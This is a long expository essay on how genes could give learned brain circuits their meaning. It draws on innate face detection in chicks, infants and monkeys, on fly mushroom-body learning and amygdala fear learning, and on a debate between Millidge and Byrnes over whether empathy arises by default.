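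The genome could easily store the address of a single neuron, which takes only 37 bits. But that address would not let fixed wiring read a particular learned concept, because the same address would lead to a different concept in the next person.

### How precise an address genes could use

The layout of the cortex narrows down where a learned concept could be, but it doesn't determine which neurons represent it. The cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so identifying one of them takes about 34 bits. If anatomy reliably leads to a patch of 10 million neurons, it supplies about 11 of those bits, and a person's experience determines the other 23. These numbers only illustrate how much information is missing, because a concept probably involves many neurons.

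For a few broad categories, knowing which patch of cortex is active may be enough. A fixed connection from the face area to an innate circuit could signal the presence of a face more accurately than the superior colliculus can. It would even work for a blind person touching someone's cheek.

But the same connection would respond to both Marco's face and Piotr's, and to both a smile and a sneer. It also wouldn't help if Ana learned of Marco's good opinion from a letter. Approval may have its own patch of cortex that nobody has found. For a fixed connection from that patch to produce the right feeling, the patch would have to separate welcome approval from unwelcome approval in everyone, and nothing in the cortex's layout for faces, places and words suggests such fine sorting.

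Predictable pathways between brain areas may be more useful to genes than predictable responses in individual neurons. Chen and Wilson (2026), in *Spatial segregation of piriform output neurons toward cognitive and emotional networks*, traced the piriform neurons that project to part of the amygdala and those that project to the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that helps judge value. The two groups occupied different positions and hardly overlapped. So a piriform neuron's position is a good guide to where its signals go, though not to which odour it responds to. A learned predictor needs only about this much order, because its teaching signal can pick out the relevant neurons in each brain.

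## Innate face detectors and what they teach the cortex

A learned predictor needs a teaching signal available before the brain has the concept. For concepts about other people, the best-studied source of such a signal is an innate response to faces. Researchers studying newly hatched chicks were the first to separate this response from learning.

### Two processes in chicks

Chicks, like goslings, imprint on conspicuous objects. Fifteen minutes of exposure can be enough, according to *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*, and the object can be a plastic cylinder. This learning depends on a small region of the forebrain. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* describes experiments in which damage to that region abolished chicks' learned preference for a coloured box or cylinder. Chicks with the same damage that had imprinted on a stuffed jungle fowl, which resembles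 the wild ancestor of the chicken, kept part of their preference, so some other mechanism was still attracting them to the bird.

Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and their colleagues traced this attraction to the head and neck, and later work narrowed it to the arrangement of the eyes and beak. The original evidence was mostly indirect. As *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks* points out, one argument was that chicks showed no preference between a whole stuffed hen and a hen's head mounted on a box. More direct evidence comes from *Newborn chicks show inherited variability in early social predispositions for hen-like stimuli*, in which chicks of three breeds chose between a stuffed hen and a scrambled one. The chicks preferred the intact hen in their first five minutes of visual experience, and the breeds did not differ significantly until later.

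The innate preference is broad. Chicks are also attracted to the heads of other birds, and even of mammals that eat chickens. *Naïve Chicks Prefer Hollow Objects* notes that chicks prefer the natural movement of a hen or a cat to that of a stiff hen turning on the spot. In a farmyard, such cues usually bring a chick to its mother, and the chick then learns her particular appearance through imprinting.

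### CONSPEC and CONLERN in newborns

In *CONSPEC and CONLERN* (1991), Morton and Johnson applied this two-part idea to human infants. CONSPEC is their name for inborn information about the structure of faces, which guides where infants look. CONLERN is a separate mechanism that learns what conspecifics look like. It does not influence where infants look until they are about two months old.

The main evidence came from moving a pattern slowly past a newborn and measuring how far the infant's eyes and head followed it. Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975), in *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, tested 40 newborns with a median age of nine minutes, who had not yet seen a real face. The infants followed a drawing of a face farther than a blank or either of two scrambled versions. Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues (1991), in *Newborns' preferential tracking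 of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*, repeated the basic result and found that the arrangement of the features and some of their details both mattered. The preference declined in the second month, around the time CONLERN should begin to influence looking.

Not every attempt to replicate the newborn face preference succeeded. Easterbrook and colleagues (1999), in *Faceness or complexity*, showed 33 newborns a blank and the same facial features in different arrangements. Turati and colleagues (2002) cite work by Easterbrook's group as a failure to replicate the preference, but judge that most studies support it. A preference in the womb would be stronger evidence of innateness. One group reported that foetuses respond more to face-like patterns of light than to inverted ones, but *Free viewing biases for complex scenes in preschoolers and adults* notes that others have questioned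 the methods.

Newborns may also be responding to something simpler than a face. Turati and colleagues found that the difference between the top and bottom of a pattern was crucial to newborns' preferences. An infant who prefers patterns with more detail in the upper half will look at faces without having a template of a face, because two eyes are above one mouth. Chicks seem to be more selective, since they prefer a face-like triangle of blobs to a vertical line of blobs that is equally top-heavy.

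Human infants and chicks nevertheless behave similarly when they see the same face. In *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, 13 newborns spent 78% of their looking time on a human face. Of 40 chicks, 29 approached the face first, rather than a pattern of visual noise. Chicks don't need a detector for human faces, so their response probably comes from the broad preference for heads.

Newborns also appear to prefer the motion of living things. *Research evidence from studies on filial imprinting, attachment, and early life stress* describes this as another similarity with chicks, and reports that newborns with a family risk of autism instead preferred non-biological motion and inverted faces. These preferences distinguished them from other newborns fairly well. A motion detector would give an innate circuit a second way to notice people, and would make different errors than a face detector.

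### Whether the detector lies below the cortex

Johnson and others proposed that the newborn preference comes from a fast route below the cortex, through the superior colliculus. Recordings from monkeys made this plausible. Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014), in *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus*, recorded 605 neurons in the colliculus, of which 216 responded to pictures. Three dark blobs on a bright oval produced faster responses than photographs of faces, drawings or simple shapes. Removing fine detail from the pictures made no difference, as expected of a crude detector. Le, Le and colleagues (2020), in *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection Is Embedded in the Monkey Superior Colliculus*, suggested that the colliculus contains an innate face detector. But monkeys trained for such experiments have presumably seen many faces,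 and the recordings do not show how the signal reached the colliculus.

In *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus* (2023, final version 2024), Yu, Katz and colleagues showed two adult macaques 150 pictures of faces, bodies, hands, fruit and vegetables, and manufactured objects, matched for contrast, size and level of detail. Sixty milliseconds after a picture appeared, about half of the 222 neurons they recorded in the superior colliculus distinguished between the categories, and almost all of those responded most strongly to faces. By then, a classifier could use the neurons' activity to separate faces from other pictures with 80% accuracy. The object and face areas of the cortex usually take 80 to 100 milliseconds to begin distinguishing categories.

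Yu and colleagues then injected a drug to silence the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the visual cortex. The drug left intact the direct connection from the eye to the colliculus, which accounts for about 10% of the retina's output (Katz, Yu and Krauzlis, 2024, *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus depends on visual cortex*). If the face signal used this connection, the preference for faces should have survived. Instead, the colliculus neurons almost stopped responding to any pictures, although they remained active when there was nothing to see.

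The most likely route therefore runs from the eye to the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, and then down to the colliculus. This conflicts with Marblestone's description of the colliculus as receiving visual input that bypasses the cortex, at least for adult monkeys looking at still pictures. But the signal doesn't depend on the cortical face areas, because it reaches the colliculus before they distinguish faces.

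The colliculus may also be less specialised for faces than these results suggest. *Express detection of visual objects by primate superior colliculus neurons* (Bogadhi and Hafed, 2023) found that its neurons responded more strongly to real objects in general than to images with similar brightness and texture. A general object detector would help direct the eyes but provide a poor teaching signal for social concepts.

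An adult monkey's wiring might differ from a newborn's, so recordings from infants matter more. In 2019, Marco Buiatti and colleagues recorded newborns' brain activity with scalp electrodes and found a stronger response to upright face-like patterns than to inverted ones. The review of imprinting and attachment research links part of this response to cortical regions that include the fusiform face area, which suggests that newborns' responses to faces already involve the cortex. The review also describes the evidence as compatible with a faster route below the cortex.

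These recordings cannot establish that the response is innate, because infants a few days old have already seen faces. *Emergence of Neural Face Selectivity in Infants Younger Than 4 Months Old* (Rekow, Arya and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier results from slightly older infants as mixed, especially when pictures appear only briefly.

### Monkeys raised without faces

A stricter test is to raise an animal that never sees a face. In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) did this with three macaques. Staff wearing welders' masks fed the infants and played with them several times a day. A curtain hid the other monkeys in the room, though the infants could hear and smell them. These three macaques, mentioned earlier, never developed normal face areas.

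The rest of their visual cortex developed well. They had areas for bodies and scenes in the usual places, and their hand areas were somewhat larger than those of normally raised monkeys. When shown 19 pictures that contained both faces and hands, all four normally raised monkeys looked more at the faces, while all three face-deprived monkeys looked more at the hands.

Arcaro and colleagues concluded that monkeys learn to look at faces because faces accompany things that matter to them. Normally raised monkeys developed this habit before their face areas became detectable, at about five to six months. The researchers propose that genes supply a map of the visual field, with some parts of the cortex handling the centre of gaze and others the edges. When an infant keeps looking straight at faces, they repeatedly activate the central part of the map, and a face area forms there. This would explain,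 without any innate category for faces, why face areas occupy similar places in different brains.

The experiment is strong evidence against a ready-made face area but weaker evidence against CONSPEC. The face-deprived monkeys first saw pictures of faces after 90 days. Human infants' tendency to follow face-like patterns declines in the second month, so a similar tendency in monkeys could have disappeared before the test or faded for lack of use.

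An earlier experiment by the neuroscientist Yoichi Sugita does not settle the matter. Sugita also raised monkeys without letting them see faces, and *Face processing in animal models* cites them as evidence of an innate preference. Arcaro and colleagues reply that the monkeys' preference for faces over objects was not statistically significant. That is a good reason not to rely on the result, but the monkeys may still have had a preference.

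Training an artificial network without faces gave a different result. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Selectively Deprived of Face Experience*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed every image containing a face from the network's training set. Face-selective units still formed, though they were less specialised than usual, and the network could still tell faces apart. Learning about other objects can therefore produce features that also work for faces. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* reports that the monkeys' face areas never became as strong as those of normally raised animals, even after later exposure to faces.

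The two sides are closer than they first appear. Margaret Livingstone, the senior author of the monkey study, later supported the idea that processes below the cortex drive early face looking, but rejected a face template. A general attraction to movement, or to small dark shapes, might be enough to make infants look at faces more often than chance, but not enough for a teaching signal that has to separate people from other things. All the monkeys in the study also tended to look at small dark regions and edges in pictures of tools and clothes pegs, so a social predictor trained by that tendency would learn about objects as well as people.

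Chicks can be tested for innate face-selectivity without months of deprivation. Kobylkov, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2024), in *Innate face-selectivity in the brain of young domestic chicks*, kept chicks from seeing faces for about a week. The experimenter wore a black mask, and the cages had no reflective surfaces. They then recorded 540 neurons while the chicks saw three dark shapes arranged as a face, the same shapes in other arrangements, and single features. They classed 43 neurons as face-selective, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

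That difference is less decisive than the paper's title suggests, because 39 neurons preferred a beak alone, and 33 preferred each of the two rearranged patterns. The combined activity of the 43 neurons is better evidence, because a classifier trained on it picked out the upright face from 11 patterns 42% of the time, against 9% by chance. The neurons were in a region involved in attention and decisions, and many responded after the picture had vanished, so they probably receive the result of face detection from elsewhere in the brain. The chicks' response therefore appears to be innate, but the experiment does not locate the detector.

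### Learning about hands from things that move

An innate cue can also teach the cortex about something the cue does not detect. In *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (2012), Ullman, Harari and Dorfman built a program that learns to find hands and then to judge where people are looking. Hands are a hard case because they are small, change shape constantly and rarely stand out in a scene.

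The program's built-in cue is a "mover" event, in which something moves into contact with a stationary object and changes it. Suppose a woman picks up a cup from a table. The program divides the video into small squares and tracks each one. The square containing the cup is still for at least two seconds. Motion then enters and leaves the square within a second, and the square is still again but looks different because the cup is gone. The program can detect this sequence without any concept of a hand or a cup.

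It learns about hands in three stages:

1. Each mover event marks a patch of the video as a probable hand, and the program follows it for two seconds to collect more views. About 65% of the marked patches really contain hands. The program trains a classifier to distinguish 2,500 of these patches from 2,500 patches taken from nearby.
2. At first the classifier finds only 2% of the hands in the videos, mostly those gripping objects, but 97% of the patches it selects are correct. The program can therefore trust these detections enough to use them as further training examples.
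3. A second classifier learns where hands are in relation to the face, shoulders and arms. If an arm is in a familiar position, this classifier can find a hand with an unfamiliar shape. The shape then helps the first classifier to find hands on arms in new positions.

After three rounds of this exchange, the program performed almost as well as a version that learned from hands that people had labelled. The videos totalled about 65 minutes.

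Ullman and colleagues also tested whether other cues could start the process. For each cue, they checked how many of 2,500 selected patches contained hands.

| Cue used to select patches | Patches containing hands |
|---|---|
| Visually striking regions | 0.5% |
| Regions likely to contain an object | 0.2% |
| Features typical of images of people | 1.8% |
| Strong motion of any kind | 16.8% |
| Mover events | 64.7% |

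Infants might instead learn to recognize hands by watching their own. The researchers tested this by training a classifier on videos filmed from near an adult's head. When it found 2% of other people's freely moving hands, about 15% of its selections were correct, compared with 97% after training on mover events.

The program learns about gaze from the same events. People usually look at an object as they reach for it, so at the start of each event, the program finds the person's face and records the direction from the face to the object. To estimate where a new face is looking, it finds the ten most similar faces in its records and averages their directions, giving more weight to closer matches. Its accuracy on people it had never seen approached that of two human observers. The researchers had excluded some difficult images, including those on which both observers were wrong by more than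 30 degrees.

This is a working example of what Cannell and Byrnes propose, a crude signal that trains a much more capable detector. *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, an earlier paper that Marblestone co-wrote, uses it to argue that brains need such built-in signals when something important is statistically inconspicuous. But in addition to the mover cue, Ullman and colleagues gave the program a ready-made face detector and a method for linking hands to faces through other body parts. They also leave open whether infants are born with a sensitivity to mover events or learn it early.

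Infants may also be able to learn about gaze without a mover cue. *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages* describes a robot that learned to follow a person's gaze from feedback on whether its head turn had brought an object into the centre of its view. An infant who finds interesting things by turning the same way as an adult could get similar feedback.

The program learns a concept of hands that lets it find them, but it doesn't acquire a motive to hold one. In Byrnes's account, that motive also requires an innate reaction to people.

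Mover events might explain why the face-deprived monkeys looked at hands. The hands of masked staff brought food, moved toys and opened cages. If monkeys have an innate sensitivity to mover events, it would have directed their attention to hands even without faces to learn from. Ullman and colleagues suggest testing this idea with infants, who should begin to expect a mechanical device to behave like a hand if they watch it move objects often enough.

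Where infants look also affects what they can learn. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning*, from June 2026, trained artificial networks on images centred on the points where 38 toddlers had looked. These networks learned to recognise objects better than networks trained with random gaze or no eye movements. An innate bias in where infants look could therefore improve the cortex's concepts even without sending a teaching signal.

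### If the detector is partly cortical

Byrnes's and Cannell's theories need a detector that works before the infant has learned the concept, sends its output along a route that genes can specify, and does not depend on the learned representation it helps to train. The detector does not strictly have to be below the cortex. One that starts in the primary visual cortex could meet these conditions, because that area is in the same place in everyone and represents simple features, such as edges, in an orderly map of the visual field.

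Yu and colleagues tested whether such simple features contain enough information to detect faces. They modelled the primary visual cortex with filters that respond to edges of different sizes, positions and orientations. A classifier using the filters' output could tell faces from other pictures with about 80% accuracy, similar to the early response of the colliculus. A model of the relay before the cortex did much worse. But the classifier had to learn from labelled pictures how much weight to give each filter. In an infant, genes would have to specify roughly suitable connections, or another innate cue would have to train them.

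A partly cortical detector would be less independent of the cortex it teaches, because visual experience changes the primary visual cortex as it matures and so could also change the teaching signal. Byrnes's explanation of how motives follow drifting concepts relies on a detector that responds to the same pattern throughout life. Basic visual responses seem stable enough for this, but a signal from the face areas would be more doubtful, because those areas need experience of faces. The voice and touch cues in Byrnes's account would not have this weakness.

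Richard Krauzlis, who led the colliculus study, suggests in the National Eye Institute's *NIH researchers discover new face detecting brain circuit* that the early face preference may drive the development of the cortex's more advanced face recognition. Recording from the colliculus of newborn monkeys that have never seen a face would show whether the preference appears early enough to do this. Silencing the relay to the visual cortex in the same animals would show whether the direct route from the eye matters more at birth than in adults.

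## Evidence that learned predictors extend innate reactions

A face detector could supply a teaching signal, but Byrnes's account also requires predictors that learn from that signal. The clearest known example of such a predictor is in the fruit fly, whose brain is small enough for biologists to map neuron by neuron.

### How flies learn about smells

The mushroom body is a part of the insect brain that learns about smells. *Olfactory navigation in arthropods* reports that when researchers destroyed it with a chemical, flies lost their learned aversions to odours but kept their innate ones. A second structure, the lateral horn, processes smells in parallel, and biologists associate it with innate responses. Its output neurons respond in much the same way in every fly. Flies therefore seem to have separate circuits for innate and learned reactions to smells.

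Three groups of neurons in the mushroom body correspond to the parts of Byrnes's predictor.

| Part of the predictor | Neurons in the fly | What determines their responses |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | About 2,000 Kenyon cells, which receive smell signals | Mostly chance |
| Teaching signal | 20 types of dopamine neuron | Mostly genes |
| Output | 21 types of output neuron | Genes fix where their signals go; learning adjusts which odours activate them |

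About 50 types of neuron carry smell signals to the Kenyon cells, and each Kenyon cell receives up to about ten inputs. Early surveys of individual cells suggested that each one samples its inputs at random. There are about 10 billion ways to choose ten types from 50, so a Kenyon cell in one fly is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in another. The genome therefore can't specify in advance what a particular Kenyon cell's activity will mean, just as it can't for a neuron in the piriform cortex.

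Kenyon cells do not sample olfactory inputs completely at random. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body*, tested the idea of random wiring against the actual connections. According to the review *Drosophila olfaction*, the full wiring diagram shows that inputs carrying food odours meet on the same Kenyon cells more often than expected by chance. This may make food smells easier to learn about.

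Some Kenyon cells receive visual signals instead. *Diversity of visual inputs to Kenyon cells of the Drosophila mushroom body* reports that these cells also sample their inputs at random, but from a small and fairly fixed group of neurons. Only 469 of the fly's 7,851 visual projection neurons supply them, directly or indirectly. Genes thus appear to determine what kind of information reaches the learning circuit, while the combinations are largely random. A predictor of social reactions could work similarly if genes gave it input from suitable areas of the cortex.

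*The neuronal architecture of the mushroom body provides a logic* (2014) describes how, in the fly, Kenyon cells meet the output neurons in 15 compartments, and each type of dopamine neuron reaches only one or two of them. Dopamine acts as a teaching signal by changing the strength of the connections in its compartment. Different dopamine neurons respond to sweet tastes, sugar or electric shocks, so the fly can learn what precedes food in one compartment and what precedes pain in another. But some dopamine neurons also respond to odours and to the fly's own movements, so they signal more than innate reward and punishment.

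When Owald and colleagues used light to activate one group of output neurons, the flies showed avoidance. Blocking the same neurons in untrained flies made the flies approach an odour they would otherwise have avoided. Reward training has the same effect. Learning therefore seems to work by changing the balance between outputs that favour approach and outputs that favour avoidance. This differs from the simple update rule described earlier, in which a predictor starts with no response and builds one up.

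### The same neuron in different flies

If learning sets what an output neuron responds to, the same type of neuron should respond differently in flies with different histories. In *Plasticity-driven individualization of olfactory coding in mushroom body output neurons*, Hige, Aso and colleagues (2015) measured the odour responses of 19 of the 22 output neuron types they recognised. Some types responded similarly in every fly, but several varied widely between flies.

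The most variable type of neuron has only one cell on each side of the brain, so the researchers could be sure of comparing the same cell. In eight flies, the left and right neurons responded almost identically within each fly but differed between flies. Random wiring could not explain this, because it would make the two sides of one brain differ as much as two flies do.

The differences did not come from overall input strength either, because the combined activity of the Kenyon cells that reach this neuron was similar from fly to fly. Hige and colleagues recorded from 24 pairs of a Kenyon cell and this output neuron, and found an excitatory connection in only seven. Flies can therefore extract different information from similar activity by connecting the output neuron to different Kenyon cells.

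Hige and colleagues then examined flies with a mutation in *rutabaga*, a gene required for learning. In eight of these mutants, the neuron's responses were about as similar between flies as between the two sides of one fly. This is good evidence that learning produces the individual differences. However, the flies had received no special training, and some had grown up in the same food vial, so the results don't identify which experiences made them differ.

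By contrast, Mittal, Gupta and colleagues (2020) found in *Multiple network properties overcome random connectivity to enable stereotypic sensory responses* that output neurons can respond alike in different flies without any learning, because each one pools signals from many Kenyon cells and the random differences in connectivity average out. The two findings are compatible, since pooling could give every fly a similar starting point from which learning moves some neurons away. The similarity among the *rutabaga* mutants fits this explanation.

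The output neurons also distinguish individual odours less well than the Kenyon cells do, but they separate attractive odours from repellent ones, and a fly can decide whether to approach something without every detail of its smell. In Hige and colleagues' analysis, vinegar and yeast, which attract flies, produced activity patterns far from those of carbon dioxide and citronella, which repel them, and a classifier never confused the two groups.

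### Training arbitrary neurons in mice

Researchers have tested the same principle in mice by choosing which input neurons to activate. They made a small, arbitrary set of piriform neurons sensitive to light, then activated the set while the mouse received a shock or a reward. After training, the light alone made mice try to get away if they had received shocks and approach if they had received rewards. The neurons did not represent any particular odour, so evolution could not have prepared a reaction to that pattern of activity.

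In *Stochastic and Arbitrarily Generated Input Patterns to the Mushroom Bodies*, Warth Pérez Arias, Frosch and colleagues (2020) found that flies could also learn from arbitrary, artificially generated patterns of input to the mushroom body. Both experiments support the claim that a teaching signal can give meaning to neurons whose meaning can't be predicted from the genome.

The mouse experiment also bears on how mice keep fearing an odour while its piriform representation drifts. The light bypassed the nose and the olfactory bulb, so the circuits behind the learned reaction must be able to use piriform activity. When mice smell a real odour, though, they may still rely on the steadier signals from the bulb. Chen and Wilson found that a piriform neuron's position helps predict where its signals go, so some arbitrary sets of neurons might be easier than others to link to a bodily reaction.

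A predictor's output must also be able to trigger the innate reaction. In mice, researchers identified cells that respond to innate rewards and punishments in the basolateral amygdala, which is built much like cortex. Activating these cells artificially produced innate bodily and behavioural responses. When the researchers activated them alongside a neutral cue, the mice learned to react to the cue. After ordinary training, mice showed the learned reaction only when these cells were active.

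The same cells can therefore contribute to both the innate and the learned reaction, and their activity can serve as a teaching signal. Byrnes's account predicts much the same, because he proposes that the reaction itself trains the predictor. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he accepts that neurons in the basolateral amygdala can act as predictors.

In *Population coding of valence in the basolateral amygdala*, Zhang and Li tracked how neurons in this region responded as animals learned from reward and punishment. At first, the neurons responded differently to a cue and to the outcome it would come to signal. With training, their response to the cue became similar to their response to the outcome. This answers, at least for simple cues, one of the questions that divide shard theory from Byrnes's account. A learned cue can set off something very like an innate reaction, as well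 as strengthening the behaviour that led to reward.

These experiments provide less evidence that the neurons make predictions and learn from their errors. Under Byrnes's rule, a predictor that already expects a shock should learn almost nothing from receiving one. Pairing a cue with a shock cannot test this, because a circuit that only linked events that happen together would produce the same reaction.

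### Fears people learn without being hurt

The inputs in these experiments were smells, lights and other simple cues. Learned predictors can explain social motives only if they also respond to the meaning of a sentence.

In *Activation of the left amygdala to a cognitive representation of fear* (2001), Phelps and colleagues told volunteers that they might receive a shock when they saw one stimulus but not when they saw another. Brain scans showed more activity in the left amygdala when the threatening stimulus appeared, even though it had never accompanied a shock. This activity correlated with how strongly the volunteers sweated. The insula, a part of the cortex involved in sensing the body, was also more active. Phelps and colleagues proposed that it conveys the cortex's representation of fear to the amygdala.

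This resembles the spoken warning about a spider. The volunteers had not learned to fear the stimulus, but they had all felt pain before, often just after realising that something was about to hurt. If a predictor had already learned to respond to the thought of imminent pain, the instruction could trigger the reaction just by producing that thought. The scans fit this explanation but cannot prove it, because something else, such as closer attention to the threat, might have caused both the amygdala activity and the sweating.

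A patient known as SP, with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain, provides stronger evidence that the reaction is separate from the knowledge. Researchers repeatedly paired a blue square with a mild shock. Most people soon begin to sweat slightly when they see the square. SP never did, although SP sweated normally in response to the shock itself. Yet SP understood the connection and explained afterwards that the shock had been predictable from the start. Byrnes's account predicts this knowledge without the bodily reaction if the cortex is working and the relevant predictor is not.

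People can also learn a fear by watching someone else or by being told about a danger. Researchers in Phelps's laboratory showed three groups a picture of an angry face. One group received shocks with the picture, another watched someone react fearfully to receiving them, and the third was told that shocks would follow. All three groups later sweated by similar amounts when they saw the picture, so by this measure feeling the shocks was no more effective than watching or being told.

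In a brain-imaging study from the same laboratory, volunteers watched a film of another person receiving shocks with a particular cue, then saw the cue themselves. The amygdala responded similarly when they learned the fear from the film and when they later expressed it, according to innovations-report's *Brain imaging study shows fears learned by observing others are similar*. *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance* interprets this as a sign that direct and observed fear share a mechanism.

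The teaching signal in these experiments is another person's visible fear, so they are closer to social life than the work on mice and flies. The strength of the signal also depends on the observer. In *Vicarious Fear Learning Depends on Empathic Appraisals and Trait Empathy*, people told to empathise more with the person on screen later showed the strongest fear of the cue, and the effect was greater in those who were already more empathetic.

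Another person's behaviour can also make things less frightening. The paper on socially transmitted avoidance describes an experiment in which children watched films of a peer approaching a wooden box. The children were less inclined to avoid the box after seeing the peer react positively.

But it is unclear whether the reactions to these social signals are innate. Genes may make a frightened face or a cry alarming from birth, or adults may have learned that other people's fear often means danger. Testing adults cannot separate these possibilities.

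### Why monkeys learned to fear snakes but not flowers

Experiments with monkeys show in more detail how observed fear works as a teaching signal. In an early study, six monkeys that did not fear snakes watched a parent interact with real, toy and model snakes. Five of the six quickly became afraid, and their fear extended to similar objects and to new places.

Mineka and Cook later found that observers' distress closely tracked the fear of the monkey they were watching. Observers who could not see the snake were distressed during the first session but soon stopped reacting, while those who could see it remained afraid. Mineka and Cook suggested that monkeys quickly get used to another monkey's fear, and that the observers who stayed afraid had learned from it to fear the snake itself. In another experiment, one session was enough to teach this lasting fear.

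Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, edited videotapes of frightened monkeys so that some observer monkeys saw them apparently reacting to toy snakes or a toy crocodile, and others to flowers or a toy rabbit. The observers learned to fear the snakes and the crocodile, but not the flowers or the rabbit.

The teaching signal was much the same in all the films, so something about the objects must have affected the learning. Genes may make fear easier to connect to certain shapes. Or, closer to Heyes's view, snakes may just attract more attention. Under the update rule, attention could have a large effect. If a toy snake fully activates one input and a flower activates another at a tenth of that strength, one frightening film adds 0.2 to the weight for "snake" and only 0.02 to the weight for "flower".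 The films don't show which of these mechanisms made the learning selective.

Selectivity also depends on the species and the experiment. Some non-primate animals readily learn from others to avoid things that are not naturally dangerous. In one experiment, mothers' negative expressions made human toddlers wary of harmless-looking objects as well as toy snakes and spiders. An innate bias towards certain cues could help attach a social motive to the right concept, but the monkeys' reaction to snakes does not establish that such a bias exists for people or approval.

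### A teaching signal for approval

Ana's pleasure at hearing that Marco likes her would require a teaching signal connected to approval. The experiments described here used shocks, food, smells and others' fear. Phelps and colleagues showed that the input can be as abstract as a verbal warning, but the warning was about a shock, and the skin can detect a shock but not Marco's opinion.

Research on oxytocin, a hormone that also acts as a chemical messenger in the brain, narrows this gap a little. In *Oxytocin Mediates Entrainment of Sensory Stimuli to Social Cues of Opposing Valence*, Choe, Reed and colleagues (2015) found evidence that oxytocin plays a role when animals learn to associate odours with either pleasant or unpleasant social cues. They suggested that it conveys the importance of a social cue to the piriform cortex's representation of the odour.

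The hypothalamus produces oxytocin, so an innate circuit could plausibly use it to influence what the cortex learns about others. But a signal that marks a cue as important, whether the cue is pleasant or unpleasant, would resemble Byrnes's forced attention more than a teaching signal, which has to specify the reaction. An animal can also smell, hear or touch its companions, whereas approval often has to be inferred.

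People learn to like arbitrary things. *Learning via instructions about observations* notes that they prefer an unfamiliar brand after seeing it with pictures of kittens than after seeing it with pictures of cockroaches. But an opinion about a brand is much weaker evidence of an innate reaction than sweating or a change in heart rate, because people may be reporting what the pictures made them think of.

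A more direct test could begin with gentle touch or a friendly voice, which are more likely than a compliment to have an innate effect. Researchers would look for neurons that respond to such contact before an animal has had much chance to learn about it, then pair the contact with an arbitrary cue. If silencing those neurons removed the animal's reaction to the cue, they would be a social counterpart to the amygdala cells that respond to shocks and rewards. Showing that the same neurons respond to a compliment in a letter would still require experiments with people.

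## How an innate circuit could register another person's feelings

Ana winces when Marco burns his hand on a pan, even though no nerve connects his hand to her brain. A possible explanation is self-other overlap, in which the brain uses some of the same neural activity to represent one's own state and another person's. Ana's cortex represents "I am in pain" and "Marco is in pain" with different sets of neurons, but both sets include neurons for the concept of pain. If a learned predictor forecasts her own pain partly from those shared neurons, it may also fire when Marco gets hurt. Its output would give an innate circuit some information about his feelings, even though the circuit has no sensor for them.

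### Whether empathy comes for free

Beren Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, argues that any brain built like a mammal's registers others' feelings by default. An animal experiences rewards in only a tiny fraction of the situations it can imagine, so its brain has to learn to estimate the reward for the rest. The estimate depends on what the cortex represents, and similar representations get similar estimates. Since the concept of pain applies to anyone, a brain that has learned that its own pain is bad should also estimate that another's pain is bad. To prevent this, the cortex would need separate copies of every concept for itself and for others, which would take at least twice the storage and twice the experience to learn.

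Millidge applies the argument to two learned systems. One estimates reward, and when its estimate carries over to Marco's pain, Ana wants that pain to stop. The other, centred on the amygdala, forecasts bodily reactions and makes her wince. The theory predicts that nearly all mammals have some empathy and that they feel more of it for animals similar to themselves. These are weak tests of the theory, because natural selection for helping relatives and companions could also explain both patterns. A more distinctive prediction is that people who lack empathy have wider problems with learned reactions. Millidge points out that psychopathy often involves an abnormal amygdala and poor learning from punishment.

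Byrnes (2024), in *Against empathy-by-default*, replies that the brain would soon correct the mistake. A child who loves tofu might expect to like feta on first seeing it, but one bite is enough to learn the difference. In the comments on Millidge's essay, Byrnes gave the example of watching someone else eat chocolate. The observer's brain might at first predict a reward, but no chocolate arrives, so the predictor adjusts. Byrnes accepts that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but he doubts that such confusion could explain why adults drastically change their lives for other people.

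The update rule from earlier shows the problem. Suppose Ana's pain predictor has three inputs, "pain", "me" and "someone else". Her own injuries have given "pain" and "me" weights of 0.5 each, while "someone else" has a weight of 0. Her own pain therefore produces a forecast of 1. Marco's burn activates "pain" and "someone else", which produces a forecast of 0.5. But the burn sends no pain signal to Ana's brain, so the error is −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, the weight of "pain" falls to 0.4 and that of "someone else" falls to −0.1. The next time she sees someone else in pain, the forecast is only 0.3.

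| Times Ana has already seen someone else in pain | Forecast if learning continues | Forecast if learning is off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

These updates also lower the forecast of Ana's own pain to 0.77 after five occasions, but her next few injuries would restore it. If she keeps experiencing both kinds of event, the weights settle at about 0.33 for "pain", 0.67 for "me" and −0.33 for "someone else". The forecast is then 1 for her own pain and 0 for anyone else's. Both thoughts still activate the concept of pain, but only the thought of her own pain produces the reaction. Byrnes likewise distinguishes the lasting overlap in meaning from the temporary overlap in motivation.

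Millidge replied that people often do lose empathy with age and experience, and become desensitised to things they see repeatedly. Where empathy survives, the brain may detect whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and supply a real reward or penalty to match. Byrnes still cringes when he sees someone take an unexpected punch in the stomach. He suspected that if he saw this every day and stopped cringing, it would mostly be because he had learned to direct his attention elsewhere, though he did not think this was obvious. By this point they agreed that the brain needs some further mechanism to turn the overlap into lasting concern for others.

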